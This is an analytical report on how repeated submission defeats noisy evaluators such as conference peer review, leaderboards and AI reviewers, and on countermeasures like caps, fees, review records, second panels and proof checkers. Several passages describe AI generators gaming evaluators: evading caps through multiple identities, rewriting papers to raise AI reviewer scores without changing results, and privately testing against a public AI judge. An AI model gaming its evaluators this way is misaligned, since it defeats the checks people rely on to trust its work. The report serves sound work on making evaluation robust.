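The cap changes how often such a paper gets in. Without a cap, every paper above the cutoff eventually gets in. With three attempts, a paper at the cutoff gets in 20% of the time, and one with a 50% chance on each attempt gets in 88% of the time (own calculations).

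The result depends on authors having another outlet worth submitting to. They hold back their weakest papers because publishing in a modest outlet now is better than a long series of rejections. A generator that has nearly free attempts and gains nothing from the modest outlet has no reason to hold anything back, so a cap may be the only way to limit its submissions. In the estimate based on NeurIPS, a limit of two attempts gave a much lower share of false acceptances than a limit of ten and still let in most of the good papers.

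In *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei argue that the adopted caps on submissions per author affect almost no one, since hardly any ICLR authors had submitted more than 20 papers. They therefore simulated a much stricter rule, under which each lead author submits only the two papers they rate highest. In the simulation, this rule saved 24% of reviewing hours, and the papers that authors dropped were on average 0.45 standard deviations lower in quality than those they kept.

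Even so, the accepted papers did not improve. The share that came from the bottom half rose slightly, from 10.4% to 11.1%. Prolific authors had dropped some excellent papers, including about 6% of the top 3% of papers, and the conference filled the same number of places using the same noisy reviews. The savings also depend on authors judging their own papers better than reviewers do, which the simulation assumes.

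Arbuzov and colleagues also simulated ICLR's rule for new authors, which lets them submit only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors. The rule blocked 3.6% of submissions and saved about 4% of the hours. With the rule, the simulated conference accepted 89% of the top 3% of papers, compared with 91% without it. Authors new to the field made up 29% of the pool but led 76% of the blocked papers.

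One of these results comes partly from the simulation's assumption that newcomers are as able as everyone else, which means that blocking their papers cannot raise the average quality. In ICLR's own figures, however, papers with no qualified reviewer among the authors did worse than average. The rule may therefore select somewhat better than it does in the simulation, though it would still block few papers.

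ICLR's 20-paper cap is mainly meant to stop mass submission of poor work and to keep people from using coauthors to get around the rule for newcomers on a large scale. ICLR does not defend it as a way to choose better papers. The organizers find it hard to imagine anyone contributing meaningfully to 20 papers. They chose a generous number because junior researchers often cannot control how many papers their group leader joins, and a tighter limit at short notice could have put them at risk.

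On this view, the cap protects against a system that generates papers extremely fast, and its small effect on ordinary authors is an advantage. Tang and colleagues described an automated system that wrote papers fast enough to use up one author's allowance in about 50 hours (own calculation).

The political science journal's editors make a similar argument for its much tighter limit. They know of nobody who has recently published more than three articles there within 12 months, so they think the cap is very unlikely to keep out suitable work. But this evidence is weaker than it sounds, because scholars submit more papers than they publish. Someone with four good papers, each with an even chance of acceptance, would expect to publish two but could submit only three without a waiver.

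The editors also hope that scholars will assess their own work more realistically. If a scholar has more papers than the cap allows, submitting a weak one takes a place that a stronger one could have used. A scholar with only one paper to submit doesn't face this tradeoff.

Avasthi objects that arXiv's limit makes the amount of science entering the record each month depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. To some extent it already did before the limit because, as Dietterich told Gault, the volume of poor papers could delay other authors' work by days or weeks.

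### Newcomers and multiple identities

A cap on submissions per person does little to reduce the load when it comes from many people who submit one paper each. ACL Rolling Review received 10,518 submissions in January 2026 and 17,087 in May, 62% more, while its pool of qualified reviewers grew by 23% (own calculations). According to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026), 38% of the May submissions came from authors with no available publication record. Most authors whose papers contributed no reviewer had submitted only one paper.

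This is why the service refused to give newcomers one free submission. It now reviews only as many papers as its reviewers can handle. A paper submitted without a qualified reviewer enters a lottery for any spare capacity. The lottery protects reviewers but turns away good and bad papers alike.

A generator can also get around a cap by submitting under several names. If each new identity costs C and allows k attempts, the cap amounts to a price of C/k per attempt, so there is effectively no cap when identities are free.

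Submitters can get around some limits without using false names. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to avoid arXiv's limit by having different coauthors submit their papers. ICLR acknowledges that its rule for newcomers gives qualified reviewers a reason to offer "gift authorships" on work they did not contribute to, and it is looking for such arrangements.

Organizations respond by making identities harder to obtain or misuse. The political science journal forbids anyone to hold more than one profile. ACL Rolling Review requires every author to have a complete profile, including ORCID, a standard identifier for researchers, and penalizes people who manipulate accounts. Gault reports that since January 2026 arXiv has required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author, whereas an academic email address used to be enough. Each of these measures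 raises C, but it does so for honest newcomers too, who have fewer contacts who could help.

Counting attempts is easier for a company that oversees its own AI agents, because it assigns the tasks and keeps the logs. It can count attempts per task without knowing which agent or account made them.

### How much an attempt has to cost

Suppose acceptance is worth R to a generator, each attempt costs c, and the evaluator accepts the work with probability p. An attempt then gains pR − c on average. It is a losing bet if

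c > pR

Retrying does not help the generator. If it resubmits until acceptance, it makes 1/p attempts on average and its expected gain is R − c/p, which is negative under the same condition. A high enough price therefore deters bad work even when attempts are unlimited.

In the normal model fitted to NeurIPS, a median paper has a 13% chance of acceptance by each panel, so a price per attempt just above 13% of the reward deters its author from submitting. A paper exactly at the true bar, the quality that separates the top 22.7% from the rest, has a 39% chance. At a price of 13%, its author still gains an average of 26% of the reward per attempt, or about two thirds of the reward in total if they resubmit until the paper is accepted.

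The table extends this to other prices. It assumes that authors know their papers' chances, care only about their average gain and resubmit until their papers are accepted, and that the conference keeps the same acceptance bar (own calculations).

| Price per attempt, as a share of the reward | Weakest paper worth submitting is better than | False acceptances, as a share of accepted papers | Average attempts per accepted paper |
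|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% of papers | 73% | 14 |
| 5% | 32% | 66% | 5.7 |
| 13% | 50% | 54% | 3.3 |
| 25% | 66% | 34% | 2.2 |
| 39% | 77% | 0% | 1.7 |

A price of 13% produces about the same share of false acceptances as a cap of five attempts, 56%. Unlike the cap, it never shuts out a good paper that has been unlucky several times. But if the price were high enough to remove all false acceptances, even a paper better than 90% of the others would cost its author about 62% of the reward in fees.

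The weakest assumption is that authors know their chances. The median author in the NeurIPS 2021 survey expected a 70% chance of acceptance, and an author with that expectation would pay any price below 70% of the reward. Overconfident authors would keep submitting median papers at a loss, at least until rejections lowered their expectations. Prices may work better on the operator of an AI system who can estimate p from hundreds of logged verdicts.

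*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan, Sklar and Soloff, 2022) applies the same reasoning to a regulator who must decide whether to approve a product. The developer knows more about the product than the regulator does and pays for the trial. Whether a bad product is worth testing for the developer depends on the trial's cost, its error rate and the profit from approval. If a worthless drug has a 5% chance of passing, a trial that costs $10 million deters its developer only if approval is worth less than $200 million (own calculation). If approval is worth more, the regulator needs a stricter or more expensive trial.

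### Paying in money or in reviews

Many economics and finance journals charge authors a submission fee, often a few hundred dollars. A $300 fee would deter an author from submitting a median paper only if acceptance were worth less than about $2,300 to them. An AI system's own costs can deter retries in the same way. If each revision costs $65, as it does for the AppliedScientist system, retrying a median paper loses money when acceptance is worth less than $500 (own calculations).

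The main objection to a fee is that people differ in their ability to pay. A company would hardly notice $300, but the same fee might make a student in a poor country give up on a good paper. The fee then selects for wealth as well as quality. Waivers help such students but bring back free attempts for anyone who can get one.

If the fee is refunded on acceptance, authors pay only for rejected submissions. A deposit of about 15% of the reward is enough to deter authors from submitting a median paper. An author whose paper is at the true bar then gains an average of 30% of the reward per attempt, compared with 26% under a nonrefundable fee (own calculation). Authors still need the money in advance.

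ACL Rolling Review requires labor instead of a fee. Each submission must name a qualified person who will serve as a reviewer or area chair. One person can support at most two submissions and may have to write up to ten reviews. That is up to five reviews per submission, or ten hours of expert time at two hours per review. Resubmissions carry the same requirement because they need as many reviewers as new papers do.

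This requirement supplies the labor that repeated attempts use up, and is hard for an AI system to meet by itself. The person who serves must also vouch that the paper is ready for a leading conference, which adds a check before any panel sees it. Someone who can support only two papers has a reason to refuse weak ones.

Many newcomers cannot review in return for submitting because they are not yet qualified. They may nominate a non-author to review instead, if they know someone willing, and ACL Rolling Review plans to match some of them with mentors. The reviewing requirement also takes less effort to meet if reviewers let an AI system write their reviews. ICLR describes this as a related challenge, and ACL Rolling Review can suspend reviewers who break its rules on AI.

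Penalties affect only some submitters. Gault reports that in May 2026 arXiv said it would ban researchers for a year if they submitted careless AI-generated work. A careful author would lose nothing unless a moderator made a mistake, but someone who submits many poor papers could lose a year of submissions if they cannot easily return under another name.

### Averaging old reviews with new ones

In the normal model, a median paper has a 75% chance of being accepted by at least one of ten fresh panels. If the conference instead decides by averaging the ten panels' scores, the paper's chance of acceptance is 0.3%.

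The average of ten panels' scores varies less than a single score, so if the conference judges papers by their average, it has to lower its bar from 0.748 to about 0.58 to keep accepting 22.7% of them. About 14% of the accepted papers are then false acceptances, compared with 64% when approval from any one of ten panels is enough (own calculations).

In practice an evaluator would decide after each attempt rather than wait for ten panels. It could average all the scores so far and accept the paper as soon as the average clears the bar for that number of panels. A median paper then has about a 19% chance of acceptance within ten attempts. Most of this comes from the 13% chance on the first attempt, when there are no earlier scores to average.

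After a first rejection, averaging both panels' scores separates good papers from weak ones better than relying on a fresh panel alone. A rejected median paper has a 13% chance of acceptance from a fresh panel but only 3.7% if the evaluator averages the scores. For a rejected paper better than 90% of the others, the chance falls from 62% to 47% (own calculations). With averaging, even a small price would deter most weak resubmissions.

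These figures apply to work that has not changed. If the authors have fixed a faulty proof, an old review that found the fault should no longer lower the score. ACL Rolling Review asks authors to answer each criticism and explain what they changed. Reviewers can use these answers to decide which criticisms still apply.

Zhang and colleagues found a much smaller benefit from keeping records. A conference that limited resubmissions or reused earlier reviews could maintain the same quality, or improve it slightly, with less reviewing. The reduction in reviewing was sometimes marginal, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that such policies are worth introducing everywhere. They call this analysis preliminary, and it covers only a simple model in which papers are either good or bad and reviewers recommend acceptance or rejection.

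Part of the difference is probably that authors in their game hold back weak papers and the conference sets its bar with resubmissions in mind, while the 75% figure assumes an unchanged bar and a generator that keeps trying. A record of past verdicts should therefore be more useful against a generator whose attempts are nearly free than in a community of impatient human authors, but nobody appears to have tested this.

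### Recognizing variants and avoiding anchoring

A record helps only if the evaluator recognizes a resubmitted work. ACL Rolling Review requires authors to link the earlier version, and rejects without review any paper whose authors hide one. A paper with new experiments, a better method or even a substantial shift of topic still counts as a resubmission, unless the topic is so different that the old reviews are irrelevant. The record also remains if authors withdraw a paper after it has received a review.

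Such a rule relies on submitters' honesty unless someone also searches for similar papers, and AI systems can easily reword a text. Even an imperfect search helps, though. If an evaluator recognizes and rejects four out of five returning variants and sends the rest to fresh panels, a median paper's chance of acceptance within ten attempts falls from 75% to 31%. If the evaluator recognizes only half of the variants, the chance falls to 52% (own calculations).

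Looser matching would catch more variants of an earlier submission, but it would also link papers that merely share a topic, so an honest follow-up study would be held back by another paper's poor reviews. A single conference's records also miss submissions made elsewhere. ACL Rolling Review can track more of these because several conferences use its reviews.

Old reviews can also influence new ones through *anchoring*, the tendency to stay close to the first number one sees. Suppose nine later panels each weight the first panel's score and their own reading equally. The average of all ten scores is then only about as informative as the average of three independent panels (own calculation). An unlucky first verdict would hurt a good paper for years, and a lucky one would help a weak paper.

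ACL Rolling Review shows new reviewers the previous reviews and the authors' response only after they have submitted their own initial review. This keeps their first impressions independent and still lets them use the record to correct mistakes. By default, though, a revised paper returns to its original reviewers where possible. They are well placed to check the changes, but they are likely to repeat their errors. Reusing reviewers limits lucky acceptances of weak papers but also makes it harder for a good paper to recover from a mistaken rejection.

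A simpler record would contain only the number of attempts. Late acceptances are mostly mistakes, so an evaluator who knew that a paper was on its eighth attempt could demand stronger evidence. The evaluator would not see old reviews, and so could not anchor on earlier scores.

### Publishing every attempt

Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena permanently publish the score of every model it tests, including private variants, and never let a company retract a score. They also propose a public limit on how many private tests a company can run at once, for example three.

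Publishing every score lets readers allow for luck, though it does not lower n. After 3,000 votes, the scores of ten identical models would have a standard deviation of about six points. If the models' true scores instead had a standard deviation of 20 points, the published scores would have a standard deviation of about 21 (own calculation). Readers could use the spread of all ten scores to judge whether the best model was likely to be better or just lucky, which they could not do from the top score alone.

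A published list would also show readers when they were comparing one company's best of many tests with another's only test.

Companies might stop testing unfinished models if a poor score would stay public forever. Singh and colleagues accept that private testing has legitimate uses, such as keeping a model anonymous before its release. A site could allow this and still keep a full public record if it published all the scores after the release, including those of variants that the company abandoned.

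ICLR's practice of publishing rejected papers under their authors' names works in a similar way, and its organizers consider it especially valuable now that AI systems can produce papers easily. They think anyone who asks for reviewers' time should be willing to be associated with the paper whatever the verdict. Each submission therefore puts the author's reputation at risk. The risk is highest for well-known researchers and close to zero for someone who uses a name only once.

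## Changes to the judging itself: more judges, second panels, staged review and proof checking

Caps, prices and records make repeated attempts rarer or less rewarding, but they don't make each panel's verdict less noisy. An evaluator can also change how it reaches a verdict. Several such changes work well against a generator that resubmits the same work, but fail if the generator varies its work until a version appeals to a bias most judges share.

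### More judges for each verdict

Averaging the scores of k independent reviewers divides the variance of their noise by k and leaves their shared bias as it was. If one review's noise has v times the variance of quality, two panels of k reviewers have a correlation of

1 / (1 + v/k)

*Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* sets v at 2.45 so that the scores of two three-judge panels correlate at 0.55, as they did at NeurIPS in 2014. By the same formula, the correlation rises to 0.77 for panels of eight and 0.89 for panels of twenty (own calculation).

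Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a conference that moves from three full reviews per paper to eight. For a paper ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%, the chance of acceptance rises from 74% to 90%, but expert time rises from 6 hours per submission to 16. The extra reviews do little to improve the choice of highlighted papers, because area chairs make that choice and add their own noise. A top-0.5% paper's chance of being highlighted rises only from 37% to 43%. That chance would rise to 66% without any extra reviews if chairs followed the reviewers' average scores.

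That simulation does not include resubmission. If a generator submits a median paper up to ten times, raising the number of reviews per attempt from three to eight cuts the paper's chance of acceptance from 75% to 47%. Experts would spend about 120 hours on the paper instead of 35 (own calculations, with the acceptance rate unchanged).

Extra reviews look less useful in *A System-Level Analysis of Conference Peer Review*, where authors resubmit good papers until a panel accepts them, so an unlucky rejection only delays a paper. More reviews per round mean fewer rounds, but Zhang and colleagues found that using more than three reviews per round rarely improved the outcome.

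Better reviews helped much more. Suppose half of all papers are good, each submission gets three reviews, and the conference sets its bar so that only good papers are worth submitting. The conference then needs about 6.7 reviews per paper over all rounds if reviewers are right 60% of the time, but only 3.4 if they are right 70% of the time. Further gains in accuracy help less once reviewers are right about 75% of the time.

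So extra reviews mostly protect authors who submit only once, while more accurate reviews also reduce the work created by authors who keep resubmitting. Neither study measured how much more time reviewers would need to raise their accuracy from 60% to 70%.

### When a majority vote backfires

More judges can even make accepted work worse. Iyengar worked out exactly when this happens for a generator that retries until a majority of k judges accepts. Let T₁ and F₁ be the chances that one judge accepts good and bad work, and Tₖ and Fₖ the chances that a majority of k judges does. The vote lowers precision in the long run if

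Fₖ / F₁ > Tₖ / T₁

In other words, voting backfires if it multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies correct ones.

Iyengar constructed an example in which a majority vote among many judges has lower precision than a single judge. In the example, 40% of answers are correct, and every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers and rejects the other 10%. Of the wrong answers, 60% are plausible and fool a judge 75% of the time, while the other 40% fool a judge 5% of the time. A single judge therefore accepts 90% of correct answers and 47% of wrong ones, for a precision of 0.561. The majority vote still accepts 90% of correct answers, but it accepts every plausible wrong answer, because each one fools most judges, and rejects the rest. It therefore accepts 60% of wrong answers, and precision falls to 0.500.

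Voting can increase false acceptances and still improve precision. If every correct answer convinces 60% of judges, a vote among many judges accepts all the correct answers, and precision rises from 0.460 to 0.526 even though the vote accepts the same plausible wrong answers.

Iyengar also measured the effect with eight AI judges. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight. Replacing one verdict with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for correct ones. Precision fell on 61% of the problems, though average precision hardly changed. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and using nine verdicts raised average precision from 0.569 to 0.638. When the generator made 64 attempts, the share of questions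 with a correct final answer rose by 4.8 percentage points.

Before adding judges, an evaluator therefore has to find out whether most bad work fools most judges. Iyengar recommends testing this in a small trial on work of known quality.

Human judges can meet the condition too. In the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues, people approved about 70% of wrong answers from the model trained on chatbot votes. If every wrong answer were equally convincing, a majority of three readers would approve 78% of them, and a panel that required all three to approve would pass 34% (own calculations).

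### A second panel for winners

An evaluator can require two panels to agree, and limit the extra reviewing, by sending work to the second panel only if the first accepts it. The chance of acceptance per attempt then falls from p to p². In the normal model fitted to NeurIPS, a median paper's chance falls from 13% to 1.7% per attempt, and from 75% to 16% within ten attempts. A paper exactly at the true bar has only a 15% chance of passing both panels on one attempt, but an 80% chance within ten.

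The table shows the results of applying this rule to all papers (own calculations). As before, the papers that deserve a place are the 22.7% with the highest quality.

| | One panel, one attempt | One panel, ten attempts | Two panels, one attempt | Two panels, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers accepted | 23% | 62% | 11% | 35% |
| False acceptances, as a share of accepted papers | 38% | 64% | 17% | 39% |
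| Deserving papers that get in | 62% | over 99% | 41% | 96% |

With a second panel, ten attempts produce about the same share of false acceptances as a single attempt without one. The second panel mostly hurts people who write good papers but give up after one rejection.

The second panel adds an average of about 1.4 expert hours per new submission, since it reads fewer than a quarter of them. If generators persist, experts would spend about 63 hours on a median paper over up to ten attempts, compared with 35 under the usual rule, because the paper is resubmitted more times (own calculations).

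A conference could instead keep one panel and raise its bar until only 11% of new papers pass. A median paper would then have a 29% chance of acceptance within ten attempts, almost twice its chance with two panels, while a paper at the true bar would have an 83% chance (own calculations). Two panels do better because weak work has to get lucky with both. They also protect much better against occasional lapses by judges. If each panel independently accepts 1% of papers unread, both will accept only one paper in 10,000 unread.

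Alternatively, the evaluator can require a second panel only for resubmitted work. A median paper then has a 25% chance of acceptance within ten attempts, and a paper at the true bar has an 86% chance (own calculations). Authors who submit once lose nothing, but the evaluator has to recognize resubmissions.

The NeurIPS experiments support these figures for a single attempt, because the 2021 panels both accepted 99 of 882 papers. Nobody has tested the rule on authors who could respond to it. The closest evidence is a simulation by Roebber and Schultz, cited by Zhang and colleagues. In it, requiring unanimous support for grants discouraged researchers from submitting many proposals.

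The second panel should not know that the first accepted the work, because anchoring will make it more lenient. Even an independent panel corrects few of the errors that most people make. In Anthropic's test of its coding agent, people missed a planted dangerous command 86.4% of the time. If a second, independent person checked every approval, the command would still be approved 74.6% of the time (own calculation).

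A second panel helps in Iyengar's example, where the plausible wrong answers fool most judges but not all. Requiring two judges to accept raises precision from 0.561 to 0.639, whereas a majority vote among many judges lowers it to 0.500 (own calculation).

### Staged review

Conferences give the same three reviews to a hopeless paper as to a promising one. Arbuzov and colleagues propose a staged process that ranks papers cheaply first and saves full reviews for those near the top. This is how it would handle 1,000 submissions:

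| Stage | Who judges | Papers at the start | Papers left | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check for clear writing and basic errors | AI system | 1,000 | 800 | 0 |
| Ranking of short summaries | One author from each submission | 800 | 300 | 1,600 |
| Three full reviews each | The same authors | 300 | 245 accepted | 1,800 |

An AI system drafts each summary in a fixed format covering the problem, the idea, the claimed result and the evidence, and the paper's authors correct it. Each reader then ranks ten summaries, which takes about an hour. Twenty readers rank each paper, each against a different random set. Ranking takes less time than scoring, and it cancels out differences in severity between readers, because a harsh reader is equally harsh to all ten.

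Reviewers of the full papers check whether the finalists deliver what their summaries claim. The final ranking combines both stages but gives 87% of the weight to the summary rankings, because twenty people have ranked each summary and only three have reviewed each full paper.

In the simulation, this takes 3.4 expert hours per submission instead of 6, and it selects better:

| Paper's true rank | Accepted today | Accepted with staged review |
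|---|---|---|
| Top 3–10% | 74% | 95.5% |
| Top 10–25% | 51% | 68.5% |
| Top 25–50% | 26% | 18% |
| Bottom half | 5% | 0.3% |

Arbuzov and colleagues did not model resubmission, but these rates give a rough idea of its effect. If every paper in a group had the group's average chance of acceptance each time, ten attempts under staged review would get 3% of the bottom half accepted, compared with 40% today. In the group just below the acceptance threshold, 86% would still be accepted, compared with 95% today (own calculations, which overstate the totals because papers within a group differ). Staged review would therefore keep out nearly all poor papers, even after repeated submission, but would hardly affect near misses.

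The design's biggest untested assumption is that ranking a short summary is no noisier than a full review. If summary rankings are three times as noisy, the design still accepts 86% of papers in the top 3–10%. Its accuracy falls to today's level only if all of its human readers are about six times as noisy as today's reviewers. A quicker version matches today's accuracy in two hours per submission, but it does worse than today if readers are only twice as noisy.

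Some evidence suggests that people can rank short texts this way. At ALMA, a radio observatory in Chile, applicants for telescope time rank one another's proposals in sets of ten. Over more than 8,000 proposals, their rankings followed the same broad trends as those of the earlier expert panels, with a similar spread. However, ALMA began hiding applicants' and reviewers' identities from each other when it replaced the panels, so nobody can separate the effects of the two changes.

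The simulation also leaves out cheating. Readers gain by ranking competitors low, and groups of authors could agree to favor one another. Random sets of papers and twenty readers per paper make collusion harder, but nobody has tested these defenses.

A generator that searches for biases that judges share might exploit summaries more easily than full papers. A summary contains claims without most of the evidence, and only the finalists get the full review that would catch an exaggeration. Arbuzov and colleagues also worry that twenty quick rankings may favor work that is easy to summarize and hard to dispute.

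Authors whose papers fail before the final stage get no written review. They receive an automatic report and, if the paper reached the second stage, its average rank among the summaries. A generator would learn less from each rejection, but so would an honest author who wants to improve.

### Rankings from the submitter

Authors with several papers usually have some idea which is the best. Weijie Su, a statistician, designed a way to use this knowledge without extra reviewing. Authors rank their own papers before they see any reviews. The conference then adjusts the review scores to fit the ranking, keeping the sum of squared changes as small as possible.

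Suppose an author ranks paper A above paper B, but reviewers give A a 5 and B a 7. The closest scores that fit the author's ranking are 6 for both papers. If the bar for acceptance is 6.5, B no longer gets in. If the reviewers' scores already match the author's order, they stay the same.

An author might lie about the order. Su proved that an author does best by reporting it truthfully under certain assumptions, including that each extra point of score is worth at least as much to the author as the one before. That assumption does not quite fit a conference, where extra points above the bar may be worth nothing.

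Su and colleagues tried the method in 2023 at ICML, another large machine-learning conference. They asked authors with several submissions to rank them, and found that the adjusted scores were closer than the original scores to ratings from reviewers left out of the adjustment. The conference did not use the rankings in its decisions, so authors had little reason to lie. The experiment supports the claim that authors know something useful about their papers, but it doesn't show that they would stay honest if acceptance depended on their rankings.

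The method reduces the luck in best-of-n when a generator submits all its versions together under one name. If two versions are identical, the higher score is too high by an average of 0.56 standard deviations of the noise, and the adjustment reduces this to 0.28, whichever order the submitter gives (own calculation). The method has no effect on a single paper that is resubmitted year after year, or on versions submitted under different names. A submitter who knows what reviewers like can also rank the most appealing version first.

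### Reporting only clear improvements

Each verdict also gives a generator information about the evaluator. Machine-learning competitions face this problem when entrants repeatedly submit predictions for a test set whose answers the organizers keep secret. Entrants learn a little about those answers from each score, and after many submissions they can fit the test set closely without making a better model.

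In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) proposed giving entrants less information about their scores. Their algorithm compares each new submission with the entrant's best reported score so far. If the new score is better by more than a fixed margin, the algorithm reports it, rounded to a multiple of that margin. Otherwise it repeats the old score, so the entrant learns only that the new submission was not clearly better.

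This works because an entrant's score can improve only a limited number of times. On a scale from 0 to 1 with a margin of 0.01, there can be about a hundred improvements, however many submissions the entrant makes. That leaves few possible histories of feedback for an entrant to exploit. Blum and Hardt proved that with k submissions and n test items, the error in the best reported score is at most on the order of

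(log k / n)^(1/3)

If every score is reported, as is usual, the error can grow with √k. Going from a thousand submissions to a million then multiplies the error by about 32, compared with at most about 1.26 for the limit above (own calculation).

Blum and Hardt also simulated an entrant who tried to inflate their score as much as possible. Scores reported the ordinary way quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's scores stayed close to the true ones. On real submissions from a competition on the website Kaggle, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's own method. That competition had little inflation to begin with, so this result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to honest entrants.

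According to the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), the design rests on the principle that researchers care only whether they have beaten their previous best. The simplest version tracks each entrant separately, so it assumes that nobody uses several accounts, a weakness that *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) also raises. Blum and Hardt describe a more cautious version that avoids this assumption by tracking each place on the leaderboard instead.

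The Ladder works poorly with human judges. Its guarantee is for a fixed test set, where the same submission always gets the same score. A new human panel gives a new score, so an unchanged paper can eventually beat its old score by luck, and the algorithm would then publish the higher score. A wide margin delays this but also hides real improvements. The Ladder also withholds the explanations that make human review useful to honest authors.

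It would fit better where thousands of votes have averaged out most of the noise, as on Chatbot Arena. After two identical models have received 3,000 votes each, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 9 points. If the site reported a private variant's score only when it beat the company's best by 18 points, an identical copy's score would be reported about 2% of the time on any one comparison (own calculation). Companies would learn less from each private test, though they could still learn from the prompts that voters send.

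### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer takes almost no expert time and may be more consistent than people. *APRES* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) imitated the NeurIPS experiments with four AI models from OpenAI and Google. Each model reviewed the papers, then compared them in pairs, and the researchers counted the top quarter as accepted. Two runs of one model, or two models from the same company, usually agreed more often than human committees do. Some models from different companies disagreed with each other more than if they had chosen papers at random.

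The comparison somewhat favors the models, because each ranking combined up to 20,000 comparisons. If these covered the whole test set, each paper appeared in about 15 (own calculation). Averaging that many human comparisons would also remove a lot of noise.

More consistent judging reduces the role of luck, but it also gives AI systems a fixed standard to optimize for. APRES itself shows how a system could do this. Its AI reviewer scores papers on a long list of questions chosen to predict citations, and a second AI system rewrites the text to raise the score. The researchers told the second system not to change any results and blocked edits to tables. With OpenAI's o3 model, the average score rose by 3.33 points for borderline papers and 2.98 points for clearly rejected ones, although the research was the same.

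Repeated attempts produced much of this gain. When Zhao and colleagues removed the search that tried up to 120 revisions and kept building on the best, borderline papers gained only 1.46 points. Part of the difference may be luck, since the search kept the highest-scoring revisions.

The rewriting probably also made the papers clearer, which is a real improvement for readers. In a blind test, at least two of the three human judges preferred the revised version in 287 of 364 pairs. But better writing can change both AI scores and human preferences while the evidence stays the same, which is a problem for an evaluator who wants to know whether the research is sound.

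In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 individual criticisms that AI and human reviewers had made of 82 papers published in *Nature* and related journals. The scientists judged 60% of the criticisms from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48% of those from each paper's best human reviewer. But only 86% of GPT-5.2's criticisms were correct, compared with 92% of the best human reviewers'. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes.

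The overlap between reviewers matters more for repeated submission. When Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper from two different reviewers, 21% of the pairs made the same point if both reviewers were AIs, compared with 3% if both were human. A second AI reviewer is therefore less likely than a second person to catch what the first reviewer missed, and a generator that has learned to satisfy one AI reviewer has already partly learned to satisfy another.

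One AI reviewer on a human panel does not have this drawback. It raised 27% of the points a given human reviewer made, about the same as another human did. About a quarter of its criticisms were ones that no human had raised, and scientists judged 82% of these correct. Three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of a human's points, so they cannot simply replace a human panel.

If the generator can run the same model as the AI reviewer, it can test thousands of versions in private and submit only the one that passes. A cap or a fee on official submissions would not apply to those attempts. The evaluator could use a private model or change models between rounds, but the overlap among AI reviewers suggests that testing against a public one would still help the generator. Having a human panel judge work that passes the AI review would be a better safeguard.

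### Proof checkers

In some fields, a program can check the work completely. Lean, for example, is a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check every step of a proof. A wrong proof almost never passes, however convincing it looks, so retries do almost no harm.

An early example with AI is Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which searches for proofs in Lean. In 2024, it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated them into Lean by hand. AlphaProof could try one line of argument after another because Lean rejected the steps that did not work.

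Lean can also check proofs that people wrote, but translating them by hand takes a lot of expert time. In December 2020 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean users to check a difficult theorem of his and Dustin Clausen's, because he worried that others would rely on it without reading the proof closely. Volunteers finished in July 2022 and confirmed the theorem.

Whether a checker's false acceptance rate is close enough to zero depends on how rarely the generator succeeds. If one attempt in a million is a correct proof and the checker wrongly accepts one bad attempt in a million, half of the accepted proofs are wrong (own calculation). A fault in the checker would also be a perfect shared bias, because the checker would accept the same wrong proof every time. Checking an important proof with several independently written programs guards against this, because a wrong proof would pass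 only if every program had a fault that let it through.

People still have to judge whether the formal statement matches what they meant. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because that number system has no negatives. A theorem that uses subtraction can therefore look right and mean something else. An extra assumption or an unusual definition can also make a hard problem trivial. An expert therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, but not the whole proof.

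A generator that writes both the statement and the proof can exploit this through repeated submission. It can try different statements until a person accepts one that is subtly wrong, and a valid proof of that statement will still pass the checker. Experts can prevent this by agreeing on the statement before the generator starts, which is fairly easy for a famous conjecture but harder for a new theorem. Programmers face the same difficulty when they prove that software meets a specification, because the specification may be wrong. A proof checker also cannot determine whether a theorem is interesting, and most reports, designs and medical answers have no formal statement to check.

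### The designs compared

The table shows how each design performs against the three kinds of repeated submission. The percentages are for a median paper within ten attempts. The comparable figure is 75% when one three-person panel judges each attempt.

| Design | Same work again | Best of several versions | Search for a shared bias | Expert time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight reviews instead of three | Helps somewhat (47%) | Picks better versions | No help; majority votes can backfire | 16 hours per submission instead of 6 |
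| Second panel for winners | Helps a lot (16%) | Fewer lucky winners | Little help if most judges make the same error | About 7.4 hours per new submission |
| Staged review | Stops poor work but not near misses, in simulation | Ranks versions better, in simulation | Summaries may be easier to exploit | 3.4 hours per submission |
| Submitter's ranking | No help | Reduces luck within one batch | No help | Almost none |
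| The Ladder | Works with a fixed test; fails with new human panels | Limits what scores reveal | Slows learning from scores | None |
| AI reviewers | Little to gain from the same model | Generator can select versions in private | Weakest point, as the target is fixed | Almost none |
| Proof checker | Nothing to gain | Retries are harmless | Only through the statement or a fault in the checker | Reading the statement and definitions |
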